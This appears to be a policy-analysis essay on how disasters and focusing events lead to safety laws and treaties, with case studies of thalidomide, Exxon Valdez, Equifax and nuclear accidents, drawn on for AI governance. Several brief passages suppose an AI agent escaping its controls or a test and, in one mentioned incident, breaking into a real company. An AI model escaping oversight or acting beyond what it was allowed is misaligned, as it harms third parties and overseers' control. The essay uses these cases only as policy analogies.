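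Signé also reports the criticism that the theory is too flexible to test. An analyst who already knows that a law passed can always say that the three streams joined. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis have proposed measurable signs for each stream, such as a sudden change in a social statistic or the strength of organised opposition. The theory would be more useful if researchers recorded these signs before they knew the outcome.

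### Disputes about what an event means

Birkland originally assumed that a focusing event clarifies the cause of a problem and so narrows the debate. By 2019 he had changed his mind, partly because of his research with Regina Lawrence on school shootings. After the 1999 killings at Columbine High School, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, careless parents and underfunded schools. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, measures it could pass. The Constitution protects violent entertainment, and the gun lobby was strong enough to block tighter gun laws.

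Birkland expects an event to increase the number of proposed solutions at first, then expects that number to fall as people discover which ones are unconstitutional, expensive or politically hopeless. Delay helps opponents of change, who only need to argue against hasty decisions until attention fades. Advocates have to move quickly, and they can't assume the public will draw the conclusion they find obvious.

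### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then change dramatically. They borrowed the name from evolutionary biology. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how the theory works.

Legislators can consider only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials, specialists and interest groups. Such a group holds a policy monopoly when it controls both the decisions and the "policy image", the way people generally understand the issue. If people see the issue as technical or dull, outsiders stay away. Opponents can break the monopoly by promoting a different image, or by taking the issue to another venue, such as a court, a state government or a different congressional committee. Each new venue brings in people who see the problem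 differently and attract further attention, so change can accelerate.

Nuclear power in the United States is Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case. After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in Congress promoted an image of cheap, clean energy and left the details to experts. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at licensing hearings. More congressional committees became involved, and negative articles began to outnumber positive ones. Baumgartner and Jones conclude that the old arrangement had collapsed by 1974 and that civilian nuclear power was effectively dead.

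The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blame for the industry's decline, happened five years later. People may credit an event with a change that was already well under way. Cairney warns against equating punctuations with single events, because an event may instead begin or intensify a process that lasts for years.

The theory also helps explain why brief attention can have lasting effects. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public discovers a problem with alarm, becomes enthusiastic about solving it, realises the cost and then loses interest. Baumgartner and Jones reply that organisations created during the enthusiasm remain after it fades. These organisations don't always favour safety. For example, enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1940s led to institutions that supported the industry for decades.

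### Birkland's four kinds of disaster

Most claims about focusing events rest on individual stories, but Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For each event, he recorded deaths, property damage and the number of people it might reasonably affect, and measured how much the congressional agenda changed around it. In lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), he lists three further influences on attention: media coverage, the number of groups that speak up, and the tone of their views on existing policy. He also examined who testified to Congress and what they discussed.

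Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the events he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda. What happened next varied with the type of event and how the interested groups were organised.

| Type of event | Organised groups | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | A large community of scientists and engineers | Repeated laws on safer building, and a national programme from 1977 |
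| Hurricanes | A small professional community | Mostly disaster relief, with a national wind programme only in 2004 |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups against the oil industry | A major federal law in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill |
| Nuclear accidents | Two camps that were already polarised | Much debate but less concrete change |

The comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes is the most informative, because nobody can be accused of causing either. Witnesses at congressional hearings on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also focused on relief when they had a particular earthquake in mind, but otherwise they discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Seismologists and engineers had a continuing project that each new earthquake could advance, which hurricane specialists largely lacked.

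California's history suggests how such a community develops. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, local boosters denied the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. Boosters did the same after the Santa Barbara earthquake of 1925, although some people there recognised that building codes had to change. After an earthquake struck Long Beach in 1933, California passed the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. Later earthquakes led to laws on hospitals, fault maps and bridges. Among hurricanes, Birkland thought only Andrew, which devastated part of Florida in 1992, had a comparable influence on state policy.

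Earthquakes and hurricanes also differ in ways other than organisation. Birkland points out that earthquakes come without warning, which increases dread, whereas people can evacuate before a hurricane. Engineers can also reduce earthquake damage, while protection from hurricanes relies on unpopular restrictions on where people build. Because of these other differences, the comparison can't show how much the professional community contributed.

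Some of the links between earthquakes and laws are also weak. Birkland traces California's Seismic Safety Commission Act of 1975 to an earthquake in 1971, and the national act of 1977 to several earthquakes, including one in Alaska in 1964. Elsewhere he suggests that an event's effects are visible within about two years. The people who kept campaigning probably did more to bring about the national act than the Alaska earthquake, which happened thirteen years earlier.

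Organised opponents responded differently to oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less and preferred to discuss spills in general. The nuclear industry, however, was willing to talk about Three Mile Island. That accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so the industry could present it as proof that its backup safety systems worked.

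If an AI system escaped its controls but did little harm, regulators might face much the same argument that followed Three Mile Island, especially if developers and their critics were already polarised.

### Attention, new law and learning

Birkland separates three outcomes of an event, whereas researchers often treat hearings and a new statute as the same kind of success. An event reaches the agenda when government starts considering what to do about it, and it changes policy when government adopts a new rule or programme. Learning requires policymakers to use information from the event to understand what failed and how to prevent a recurrence.

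DeLeo and colleagues stress that any of these can occur without the next. School shootings regularly reach the agenda without changing policy. A new law is poor evidence of learning, because many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

Instrumental learning is about whether a particular tool works, such as an inspection or a reporting deadline. Social learning goes deeper and changes how people understand the problem and its causes. If an AI agent escaped from a test, for example, a legislature might learn that its reporting deadline was too long, or reconsider whether companies should run such tests without outside supervision. Counting statutes would not show which kind of learning had occurred.

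### Warning shots and other kinds of event

People who discuss AI safety use several terms for events that might change policy, often interchangeably. They refer to different things:

- A focusing event is sudden and public, and it does or reveals harm.
- A near miss is a sequence of events that would have caused serious harm if one more thing had gone wrong. It may remain secret, in which case it can't focus public attention.
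- A warning shot makes a greater future danger credible before that danger arrives.
- A staged demonstration is a test or display that someone arranges to show what could happen. Its organisers choose the conditions, so sceptics can dismiss the result as artificial.
- A slow accumulation of harm consists of many small injuries that people notice mainly through statistics, as with landmines.

One event can belong to several of these categories. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test, but its victim was a real company outside the test, so it was neither a staged demonstration nor merely a near miss. It may also be a warning shot, depending on what it reveals about more capable systems.

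Some writers in the AI safety community object that the term "warning shot" is circular. If it means an event that convinces people of a danger, then the claim that a warning shot will convince people is true by definition and predicts nothing. Likewise, someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot hasn't said what would convince them. These writers add that a warning shot must do little damage, or people would call it a disaster. Sceptics can therefore reply that nothing serious happened, and a developer can fix the fault and call it an ordinary bug.

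This objection defeats any definition that depends on how people react. A better definition depends on the evidence the event provides. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a particular greater danger lies ahead, and let *E* be the event. Then *E* is a warning shot for *H* if it happens before the danger arrives and is much more likely if *H* is true than if *H* is false. In symbols, P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*) must be well above 1.

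Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that developers will lose control of a future AI system. If an incident is four times as likely when that danger is real as when it is not, the official should raise the estimate to about 31 per cent, but might not. On this definition, an incident that people miss or ignore is still a warning shot, and researchers can investigate how often that happens.

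People will still disagree about the ratio. One engineer may see an agent's escape as a sign of dangerous capabilities, while another thinks a badly configured network would let even a harmless agent escape. They can reduce the disagreement by writing down in advance which events would change their minds, and by how much. Otherwise, it is easy to decide after every incident that it was not the kind that counts.

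### The missing cases

The belief that disasters produce safety laws comes largely from histories of laws that followed disasters, which creates a selection problem. Suppose an industry has a hundred serious accidents and five lead to laws. A historian who starts from the five laws will find an accident before each one and may conclude that accidents produce laws, although the other ninety-five accidents did not.

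The historian has measured how often an accident preceded a law, P(accident | law), which in this example is 100 per cent. A forecaster needs the chance that a law follows an accident, P(law | accident), which is 5 per cent. To judge whether accidents make a law more likely, the forecaster must compare that 5 per cent with the chance of a law in a similar period without an accident. The comparison must therefore include both laws passed without an accident and accidents that no law followed.

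Birkland's study partly avoids the problem because it starts from events and includes many hurricanes that changed little. But Birkland concedes that scholars tend to choose fields "prone to disaster" and so may be selecting cases by the outcome they want to explain. AI incident databases that rely on press coverage have a related weakness, because they mostly omit incidents that attracted no attention, which researchers need for comparison.

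One solution is to compare similar events that had different outcomes. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes how Boydstun and her colleagues did this for sudden surges of news coverage that last at least a week. They found pairs of similar events in which only one had produced such a surge. The events differed in their drama, their political and cultural setting, and the space available in the news. The study is about media coverage, not legislation, but the same method would suit AI incidents once there are enough of them to pair.

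### Long crises and declining attention

Birkland's definition fits an earthquake much better than a pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues tested it on COVID-19 and found that the pandemic was rare and harmful but neither sudden nor confined to one place. Health officials also knew about the virus at least a week before the public did.

COVID-19 nevertheless dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five diseases in the *Congressional Record* and *The New York Times* over 103 quarters, from 1995 to 2020. They report that about 1.7 million additional COVID-19 cases were associated with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. They seem to have read the model's coefficient of 0.706 directly as a percentage, but coefficients in this type of model are normally logarithms, so 0.706 would imply roughly a doubling. Both figures rest on only nine months of pandemic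 data.

Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. Almost all provided money or relaxed existing rules, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues did find instrumental learning in Congress's revision of a loan programme after small businesses complained about it. They wrote during the pandemic, so they could not judge what policymakers learned later.

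Some researchers conclude that focusing events and slowly worsening statistics lie on a continuum. They classify crises by how fast cases accumulate and how long the effects last.

| | Short crisis | Long crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow accumulation | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in the United States | Avian influenza: time to prepare before a larger outbreak |
| Rapid accumulation | SARS in 2003: intense attention that faded quickly | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mainly for relief |

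DeLeo and colleagues also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan, who found that policy windows tend to open as governments accumulate experience of the same problem, rather than after a single event. If AI follows this pattern, a third or fourth serious incident could matter more than the first.

Repeated events may also reduce public attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) uses Google searches over a one-year period to compare public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The proposed explanation is that an overload of information, misinformation and political polarisation has weakened both focusing events and the stories advocates tell about them.

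The decline may be real, but the study's design can't establish its cause. Six hurricanes per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and in where they land. People may also have moved some searches from Google to social media. Searches also don't measure what legislators do. Public interest could fall while officials and specialists continued to gain the experience that O'Donovan considers decisive.

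Even a deadly, widely reported event may leave opinions unchanged. Hurricane Helene killed more than 250 people in the United States in 2024. *Climate attitudes unchanged before and after Hurricane Helene* (Lundin, 2026) reports a University of Gothenburg study which found that the storm affected neither people's views on climate change nor their intention to vote for politicians who favour stricter climate policy.

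A disaster might even delay legislation. In the theoretical model in *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a climate disaster makes the risk more noticeable but also destroys output and forces governments to pay for reconstruction, which leaves less money for preventing climate change. This effect would probably be weaker for AI safety law, because developers would pay much of the compliance costs. It could still matter for a regulator that needs public money to hire people who can test the most capable models.

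## National statutes passed after disasters

Research on focusing events suggests that a disaster mainly helps proposals that already exist. Congress's records of drafts and votes allow a closer check of this in three American cases. Congress tightened control of medicines in 1962, after a sedative deformed thousands of babies in Europe. It passed a law on oil spills in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. But it passed no comprehensive law on data security after hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit reporting company, in 2017.

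### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

The 1938 law that required American companies to test new drugs for safety also followed a disaster. Lehnhard (1973) recounts in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* that Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in 1933 to replace a weak act of 1906. Congress passed parts of it only after 107 people died in 1937 from taking the drug sulfanilamide, which a company had sold dissolved in a poisonous liquid.

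The 1938 law left large gaps. A manufacturer did not have to prove that a drug worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object to a drug by a deadline, the manufacturer could start selling it. The FDA could withdraw a drug later only by proving it unsafe.

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959. His hearings started with price fixing and led to a bill that also covered effectiveness and safety (Higby, 2017, *Looking Back at Pharmacy and the Kefauver Hearings*). His toughest proposals won little support in Congress. By the summer of 1962 other legislators had weakened the bill, and Kefauver later claimed it was losing momentum.

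Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that doctors also gave for morning sickness. It never went on sale in the United States because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it, but its American distributor had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for experimental use. Almost all the harm from the drug was in other countries, but an FDA survey in 1962 found nine American women who had taken it and given birth to a malformed child. A later count puts the number at seventeen.

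In July 1962 Kefauver told the press about the deformities to revive his bill. Both houses then passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 71 to 101 days after the story broke, depending on the starting date in July. The law came soon after the publicity, although the births had begun much earlier.

The amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. Companies also had to report adverse effects, register every year and admit inspectors at least once every two years. Researchers testing experimental drugs had to get their patients' informed consent, with some exceptions. The FDA began to review the effectiveness of every new drug it had cleared since 1938.

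Much of this had little to do with thalidomide. The old safety test had kept the drug off the American market, and a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have exposed the danger to unborn children. The FDA later gave Congress a list of ten defects in the 1938 law, and thalidomide illustrated one of them, the loose control of experimental drugs. Most of the other remedies came from earlier proposals. Kefauver's original concern, drug prices, nearly disappeared from the final law. None of the fourteen changes Lehnhard lists controls prices, although companies did have to show a drug's generic name on labels and in advertisements.

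Without the thalidomide disaster, Congress would likely still have passed some further drug law in the 1960s, but probably a weaker one, and not in 1962. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the 1962 law to national shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three-year investigation. Kefauver went to the press, evidently because he thought his bill needed help. But Congress had recently extended safety testing through ordinary committee work. A House committee investigated chemicals in food between 1950 and 1952, and its findings influenced laws on pesticides in 1954 and food additives in 1958.

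A clause-by-clause comparison of the weakened bill of June 1962 with the signed act would provide better evidence. Any provision that Congress removed before July and restored afterwards is plausibly an effect of the scandal. Letters in which opponents explained why they stopped resisting would be even stronger evidence.

### *Exxon Valdez* and the Oil Pollution Act

The Ford administration proposed a bill on oil spill liability and compensation in July 1975, nearly fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Jones (1989), who chaired the House committee that repeatedly approved the legislation, recounts its history in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*. The committee's version would have created a $200 million fund, paid for by the oil industry. Victims could have drawn on the fund when the company responsible had reached its liability limit or when nobody knew whose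 oil had spilled.

The bill also contained a pre-emption clause, under which federal law would override state law on the same subject. The committee wanted a single national system to spare companies duplicate claims and pay victims sooner. Environmental groups, and later the Senate, wanted states to keep laws that were stricter than the federal one. The House passed oil-spill bills in five Congresses and the Senate passed two, but the chambers never agreed on a text, and Jones calls pre-emption the "primary stumbling block".

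Oil-spill legislation faced other obstacles. In 1980, negotiators attached the oil provisions to a toxic-waste bill, which had momentum after the discovery of contamination at Love Canal in New York State, but dropped the provisions before the bill passed. The Reagan administration opposed the oil-spill bill from 1981 until May 1984.

Congress remained deadlocked after several large spills during these years. The *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket in December 1976 and lost about 8.5 million gallons. The House passed a bill nine months later, 322 to 59, but the Senate acted only ten days before its session ended, too late to reconcile the two versions. The *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well released at least 125 million into the Bay of Campeche, off Mexico, starting in June 1979. Congress finally acted after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about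 11 million gallons on 24 March 1989. That was far less than the French or Mexican spill, so size cannot explain why Congress acted. The location and the images may have mattered more. NOAA (2015), the US ocean agency, describes how images of oil-coated birds and sea otters shocked the country.

In June 1989, three months after the spill, the House committee still voted 26 to 16 for an amendment by Jones that would have overridden state liability laws. The full House reversed this on 8 November. It first voted 270 to 151 against an attempt to keep pre-emption, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1989 Scorecard Vote* (1989). It then voted 279 to 143 for amendments that protected state law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws*. In the newspaper's view, the spill and President Bush's new interest in the environment had weakened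 the oil industry's influence.

The House and Senate began negotiating a joint text in April 1990. Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* reports that oil lobbyists had expected the delay to help them, much as Birkland's theory predicts. Instead, more tankers had accidents. The Senate approved the final text 99–0 and the House 360–0, and Bush signed it on 18 August 1990, 512 days after the spill.

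The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised tanker owners' liability limit from $150 to $1,200 per ton and removed it for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules (Oil & Gas Journal, *Conferees Agree on Oil Spill Liability Measure for U.S.*, 1990). It also provided for a $1 billion clean-up fund, put the federal government in charge of major spill clean-ups, and required double hulls on most tankers.

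The states won the dispute over pre-emption, but only on liability. Section 1018 of the *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (U.S. Congress, 1990) lets them impose additional liability and keep their own funds. The negotiators also refused to join two international compensation agreements, which would have overridden stricter American laws. When Bush signed the act, he objected to the refusal because the agreements would have given victims access to up to $260 million per spill (The American Presidency Project, 1990). In 2000 the Supreme Court held unanimously that section 1018 protects state rules on liability and compensation but not state rules on how companies design, crew and operate tankers, according to MarineLink's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Law Preempts State Tank Vessel Regulations*.

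The case that Congress would have passed a law anyway is stronger here than for thalidomide. In 1986 Congress enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to pay for the fund, which would take effect only if Congress passed the rest of the law by September 1987. The House had also begun to compromise, and its bills from 1986 onwards let states keep their own funds. But Congress missed the deadline and extended it to the end of 1990, so a deadline alone did not force an agreement.

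People who worked on the act mostly credit the spill. Russell Randle, a lawyer who wrote a book on the act, told Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*, that the *Exxon Valdez* provided the push to overcome the disagreement about pre-emption. The votes are better evidence than a recollection from twenty years later. The House had passed bills with pre-emption before the spill and voted pre-emption down by a wide margin afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a committee that oversees shipping may have been friendlier to the industry than the full House was.

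The *Exxon Valdez* spill's effect on the content of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 is clearer than its effect on whether Congress acted at all. The earlier bills, as Jones describes them, dealt with who pays after a spill. Even the Senate's August 1989 bill did not require double hulls, which senators proposed during the 1990 negotiations. Without the spill and the accidents that followed it, Congress might have passed a compensation law in the early 1990s that did much less to prevent spills.

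### Equifax and the missing federal law

Equifax announced on 7 September 2017 that hackers had stolen Americans' Social Security numbers from its systems. The company had failed to fix a known software flaw despite government warnings. Members of Congress had already proposed legislation on such breaches. *Data Security and Breach Notification Legislation* (Dolan, 2015) examined eight proposals from that year. They would generally have required companies to protect personal data and to notify the people affected by a theft, in some cases within 30 or 45 days. All eight would have overridden state law to some extent, and 47 states already had notification laws.

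The breach revived these proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley, then chair of the Judiciary Committee, said federal standards were long overdue, and the heads of other committees held hearings. A year later, the bills had "petered out", according to Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018). By then no federal agency had taken action against Equifax either, according to EPIC's *Government Report on One Year Anniversary of Equifax Breach Finds No Action* (2018).

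People who wanted a national law disagreed about pre-emption, or whether it should override state laws. Many companies had to follow the rules of each state where they had customers, so they wanted one national standard. The Treasury also recommended a law that would override the states. Officials in the states with the strictest rules had the most to lose. At a House hearing in March 2018, an assistant attorney general from Massachusetts opposed two proposals that would have displaced her state's law, according to Axios' *States weary over national breach notification laws* (2018). PubKGroup's *Attorneys General Stress Need for State Data Breach Laws* reports that the attorneys general of 32 states objected to one of the House drafts. Consumer groups called such bills Trojan horses that would bring a small federal gain and a permanent loss of state power.

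An obvious compromise was a federal minimum that left states free to go further, much like the settlement on oil-spill liability. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wanted this, but business groups had little reason to accept federal rules on top of the 48 existing sets of state rules. Some opposed any new security rules. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that such rules would soon be out of date, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress criticizes Equifax data breach, but tighter regulations aren't likely*.

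Experts interviewed by Axios gave other reasons: the new Trump administration was chaotic, Russian election interference took up the time Congress had for cybersecurity, and shocking breaches happened nearly every year without changing the public's view. By September 2018, congressional staff were more likely to mention Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had misused Facebook data. These reasons explain why attention faded. But similar bills had been failing for more than a decade, under different presidents and in quieter years, so pre-emption better explains why attention would not have been enough.

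It had also blocked the oil-spill bills. One likely reason the outcomes differed is what each side would have had without a federal law. In June 1989 the main federal clean-up fund contained $7.3 million, while Exxon had already spent over $200 million in Alaska, so the existing system was clearly inadequate. After the Equifax breach, people in nearly every state already had a right to be notified, so supporters of strong rules could prefer no federal law to a weak one. The same calculation now affects the dispute over state AI laws.

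The Equifax breach led New York to impose strict cybersecurity rules on credit bureaus operating in the state, though Congress did not pass a comparable law. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, but it was completed before the breach and was not a response to it.

### Four conditions for a national statute

These cases suggest four conditions for turning an incident into a national statute:

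- Attribution: the public knows what caused the harm and who is responsible.
- Ready text: legislators have a draft that they can adopt or amend.
- A weakened blocking coalition: those who had stopped the proposal lose support, change their position or can no longer hold together.
- A committee or agency able to act: some body has the authority, expertise and determination to carry the draft through.

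| | Thalidomide | *Exxon Valdez* | Equifax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A named drug | A named ship and owner | A named company and software flaw |
| Ready text | Kefauver's bill | Bills since 1975 | Eight proposals from 2015 |
| Weakened blocking coalition | Probably | Yes | No |
| Committee or agency | FDA and Kefauver's subcommittee | Jones's committee | Several committees, none in control |
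| Days to signature | 71 to 101 | 512 | No comprehensive law |

The Equifax case clearly lacked the third condition and may have lacked the fourth. Committees on banking, financial services and the judiciary all took an interest, and the bills raised a dispute about which agency should enforce the law. But determined leaders can overcome divided responsibility. Oil-spill bills had to pass through three House committees, and the House leadership combined their work in 1989.

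Laws can pass slowly even when a draft is ready. The oil-spill law took almost seventeen months, despite fourteen years of drafts, because the drafts differed on the central question. The drug amendments took a few months, partly because they extended an existing law and an experienced agency was ready to apply them.

The third condition, like Kingdon's three streams, is easy to read into any law that passed, so showing that it was met requires evidence from before the final vote, such as the House vote of November 1989. The evidence for thalidomide is weaker because it is mostly the unanimous result and what people said about it later.

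### How far three cases can support a rule

Each of the four conditions can be present or absent, which gives sixteen possible combinations, and the three cases cover two of them. Attribution and a ready text were present in every case, so the comparison cannot show whether either is necessary. All three cases are American. A blocking coalition might matter much less in a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls the legislature.

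*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990: Legislation in the wake of a crisis* places the act in a pattern that includes a toxic waste law passed after Love Canal and a chemical safety law passed after the disaster at Bhopal in India. Each of these examples was found by starting from a law and looking back for a crisis, so adding more famous ones won't necessarily help with the selection problem described earlier.

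The oil spills that changed little are more informative. After the *Argo Merchant* spill, Congress knew which ship was responsible and a committee approved a bill within five months, but neither side gave way on pre-emption. This failure fits the third condition, and it involved the same country, industry and dispute as the later success.

The nearest comparison for attribution is the suspected escape of COVID-19 from a laboratory in Wuhan. The origin of the virus remained in dispute. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) includes the suspected escape in a list of events that activists have used to argue for controls on a technology, and records some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change in policy. Its author warns that some entries rest on sources he did not read thoroughly. The case also differs from the others in many ways besides attribution, so it is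 a reason to keep attribution as a condition but a weak test of it.

A later oil disaster shows how much politics can affect legislation on the same subject. BP's *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Democrats, who controlled Congress and the presidency, proposed lifting the 1990 act's $75 million limit on damages. By August, Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states had opposed the bill, and the Senate had postponed its vote. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told Mulkern that Republicans now saw an advantage in opposing environmental measures, whereas Bush had wanted a green record for his re-election campaign.

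## Treaties concluded after disasters

A majority in a national legislature can pass a safety law over its opponents' objections, but a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government that would bear most of the burden can stay out, or demand weaker wording before it signs. To produce a treaty, a disaster therefore has to change the positions of many governments, including some whose countries it didn't harm.

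Nuclear power is the best field for studying treaties concluded after disasters, because the same organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with three major accidents that had very different legal results.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. President Carter's commission of inquiry prompted the US regulator to demand better operator training and emergency planning. That December, the nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. These comparisons embarrassed the managers of badly run plants in front of their peers.

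No treaty followed, although some governments saw a gap in international law. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene a group to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of articles by nuclear lawyers. Their request is evidence against the explanation that the accident harmed nobody abroad and exposed no legal gap, so other governments had nothing to negotiate about.

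Efforts to agree on international help in nuclear accidents began long before Chernobyl. Four Nordic countries signed an agreement with the IAEA on mutual help in radiation accidents in 1963, but by 1967 the agency's members had given up on a worldwide version as unattainable. After Three Mile Island, they again put off a binding agreement because they thought it would take too long. They chose to write advisory guidelines first, which negotiators could perhaps use for a treaty later. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents with effects across borders in 1985. It also began sending inspection teams to plants whose governments invited them.

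Three Mile Island therefore had some effect on international law, but only through a later and much worse accident.

### The two Chernobyl conventions

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Soviet officials did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed for an explanation.

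In May the IAEA's board set up groups of government experts to draft agreements on notification and assistance. By August legal experts from 56 countries were meeting in Vienna, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy*. Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident. Each convention needed the consent of only three states, so the notification convention entered into force a month later and the assistance convention the following February.

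In *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes*, an article for the IAEA, Liou credits the Chernobyl accident with the swift adoption of the notification convention. The accident explains why governments acted in 1986, but existing guidelines on notification and assistance, then only one and two years old, probably also helped them act quickly.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and has crossed a border or could cross one. The state must give the time, nature and, if possible, exact location of the accident, either to the IAEA alone or to the affected countries as well. It must also report what it knows about the cause and the likely path of the material. These rules fit the purpose stated in the convention's preamble, which is to minimise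 radiological consequences across borders. But they leave out accidents that pose no cross-border risk, even if other countries could learn from them. A repeat of Three Mile Island might well have fallen outside the convention. *Chernobyl*, a note in a law journal, recommended an amendment to cover all nuclear incidents.

The assistance convention requires even less of states. A government that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can help, but it may refuse. The requesting country normally takes on legal claims arising from the assistance, so helping carries little financial risk.

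The notification convention makes two obligations optional, which shows what the most powerful states would not accept. First, states "may" report accidents with nuclear weapons or weapons tests, but they don't have to. The lawyer Berthold Moser, writing in a collection by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, calls this a regrettable omission and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to submit their weapons to international rules. India complained about it when it signed. Second, a state may declare that it does not accept compulsory arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and a number did so at once.

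The reporting duty still had substance, because it covers military reactors, including those on warships and submarines. The Los Angeles Times reported that both superpowers had agreed to this by mid-August. In 1985 either would probably have regarded such reports as a matter for its own navy.

### Binding safety rules after eight years

The 1986 conventions deal with what a state does after an accident, but they do not require anyone to run a reactor safely. Experts had suggested a convention on reactor safety since the 1960s, but governments preferred the IAEA's voluntary standards. Because a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country, governments regarded its safety as a national matter.

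Chernobyl weakened that argument but did not immediately produce a treaty. The IAEA revised its voluntary standards in 1988. In 1990 European Community members proposed a conference on the future of nuclear safety, which met in September 1991 and supported a step-by-step approach to a framework convention. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the accident. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the Soviet-built reactors that its successor states and former allies still operated.

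Some governments wanted the convention to cover the whole nuclear industry, including waste. After long argument, they limited it to civilian power plants on land. It requires each party to maintain a legal framework and a regulator, and to take safety measures, including on staffing, siting, design and emergency planning. It contains no penalties. Its drafters called it an "incentive convention" because they relied on the parties' common interest in safety. Every three years, each party reports on its own performance and the others review the report.

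IAEA lawyers who assessed this system in 2006 thought it worked better than sceptics had predicted. Attendance had roughly tripled between the first and second review meetings, many governments had begun to publish their reports, and every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. At the 2005 meeting, the parties concluded that all those present were complying with the convention. This is limited evidence of compliance, because lenient reviewers would have reached the same conclusion. Japan was already a party, and in 2011 it had the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl.

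### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Most of the radioactive material that left Japan drifted over the Pacific, so other countries suffered little direct harm. In September the IAEA's members approved an action plan on nuclear safety. Its twelve groups of measures, which included reviews of existing plants, were not binding.

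Switzerland then proposed to amend the 1994 convention. The amendment would have required new plants to be able to prevent accidents and to limit long-term contamination outside the site if one happened. Existing plants would have had to make improvements towards the same goal. The parties held a diplomatic conference on the proposal in Vienna in February 2015 but could not agree. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The parties instead adopted a declaration with similar principles but no legal duty to follow them.

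Individual governments did much more. AI Impacts notes that Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants and that Japan shut down every reactor before later restarting some. After Chernobyl, a referendum in Italy led to the closure of the country's nuclear plants. A disaster can evidently persuade a country to make a large sacrifice on its own, but it is harder to persuade that country to accept the same sacrifice under a treaty or to make other countries accept it.

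### Did the cheapest rules come first?

The order in which governments acted after Chernobyl suggests that they adopted rules quickly when those rules cost them little.

| Agreement | Adopted | Time since Chernobyl | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance conventions | September 1986 | 5 months | Report accidents and answer requests for help |
| Joint protocol on liability | September 1988 | 29 months | Let victims in more countries claim compensation |
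| Convention on Nuclear Safety | June 1994 | 8 years | Regulate plants and submit to review |
| Waste convention | September 1997 | 11 years | Regulate spent fuel and waste, and submit to review |
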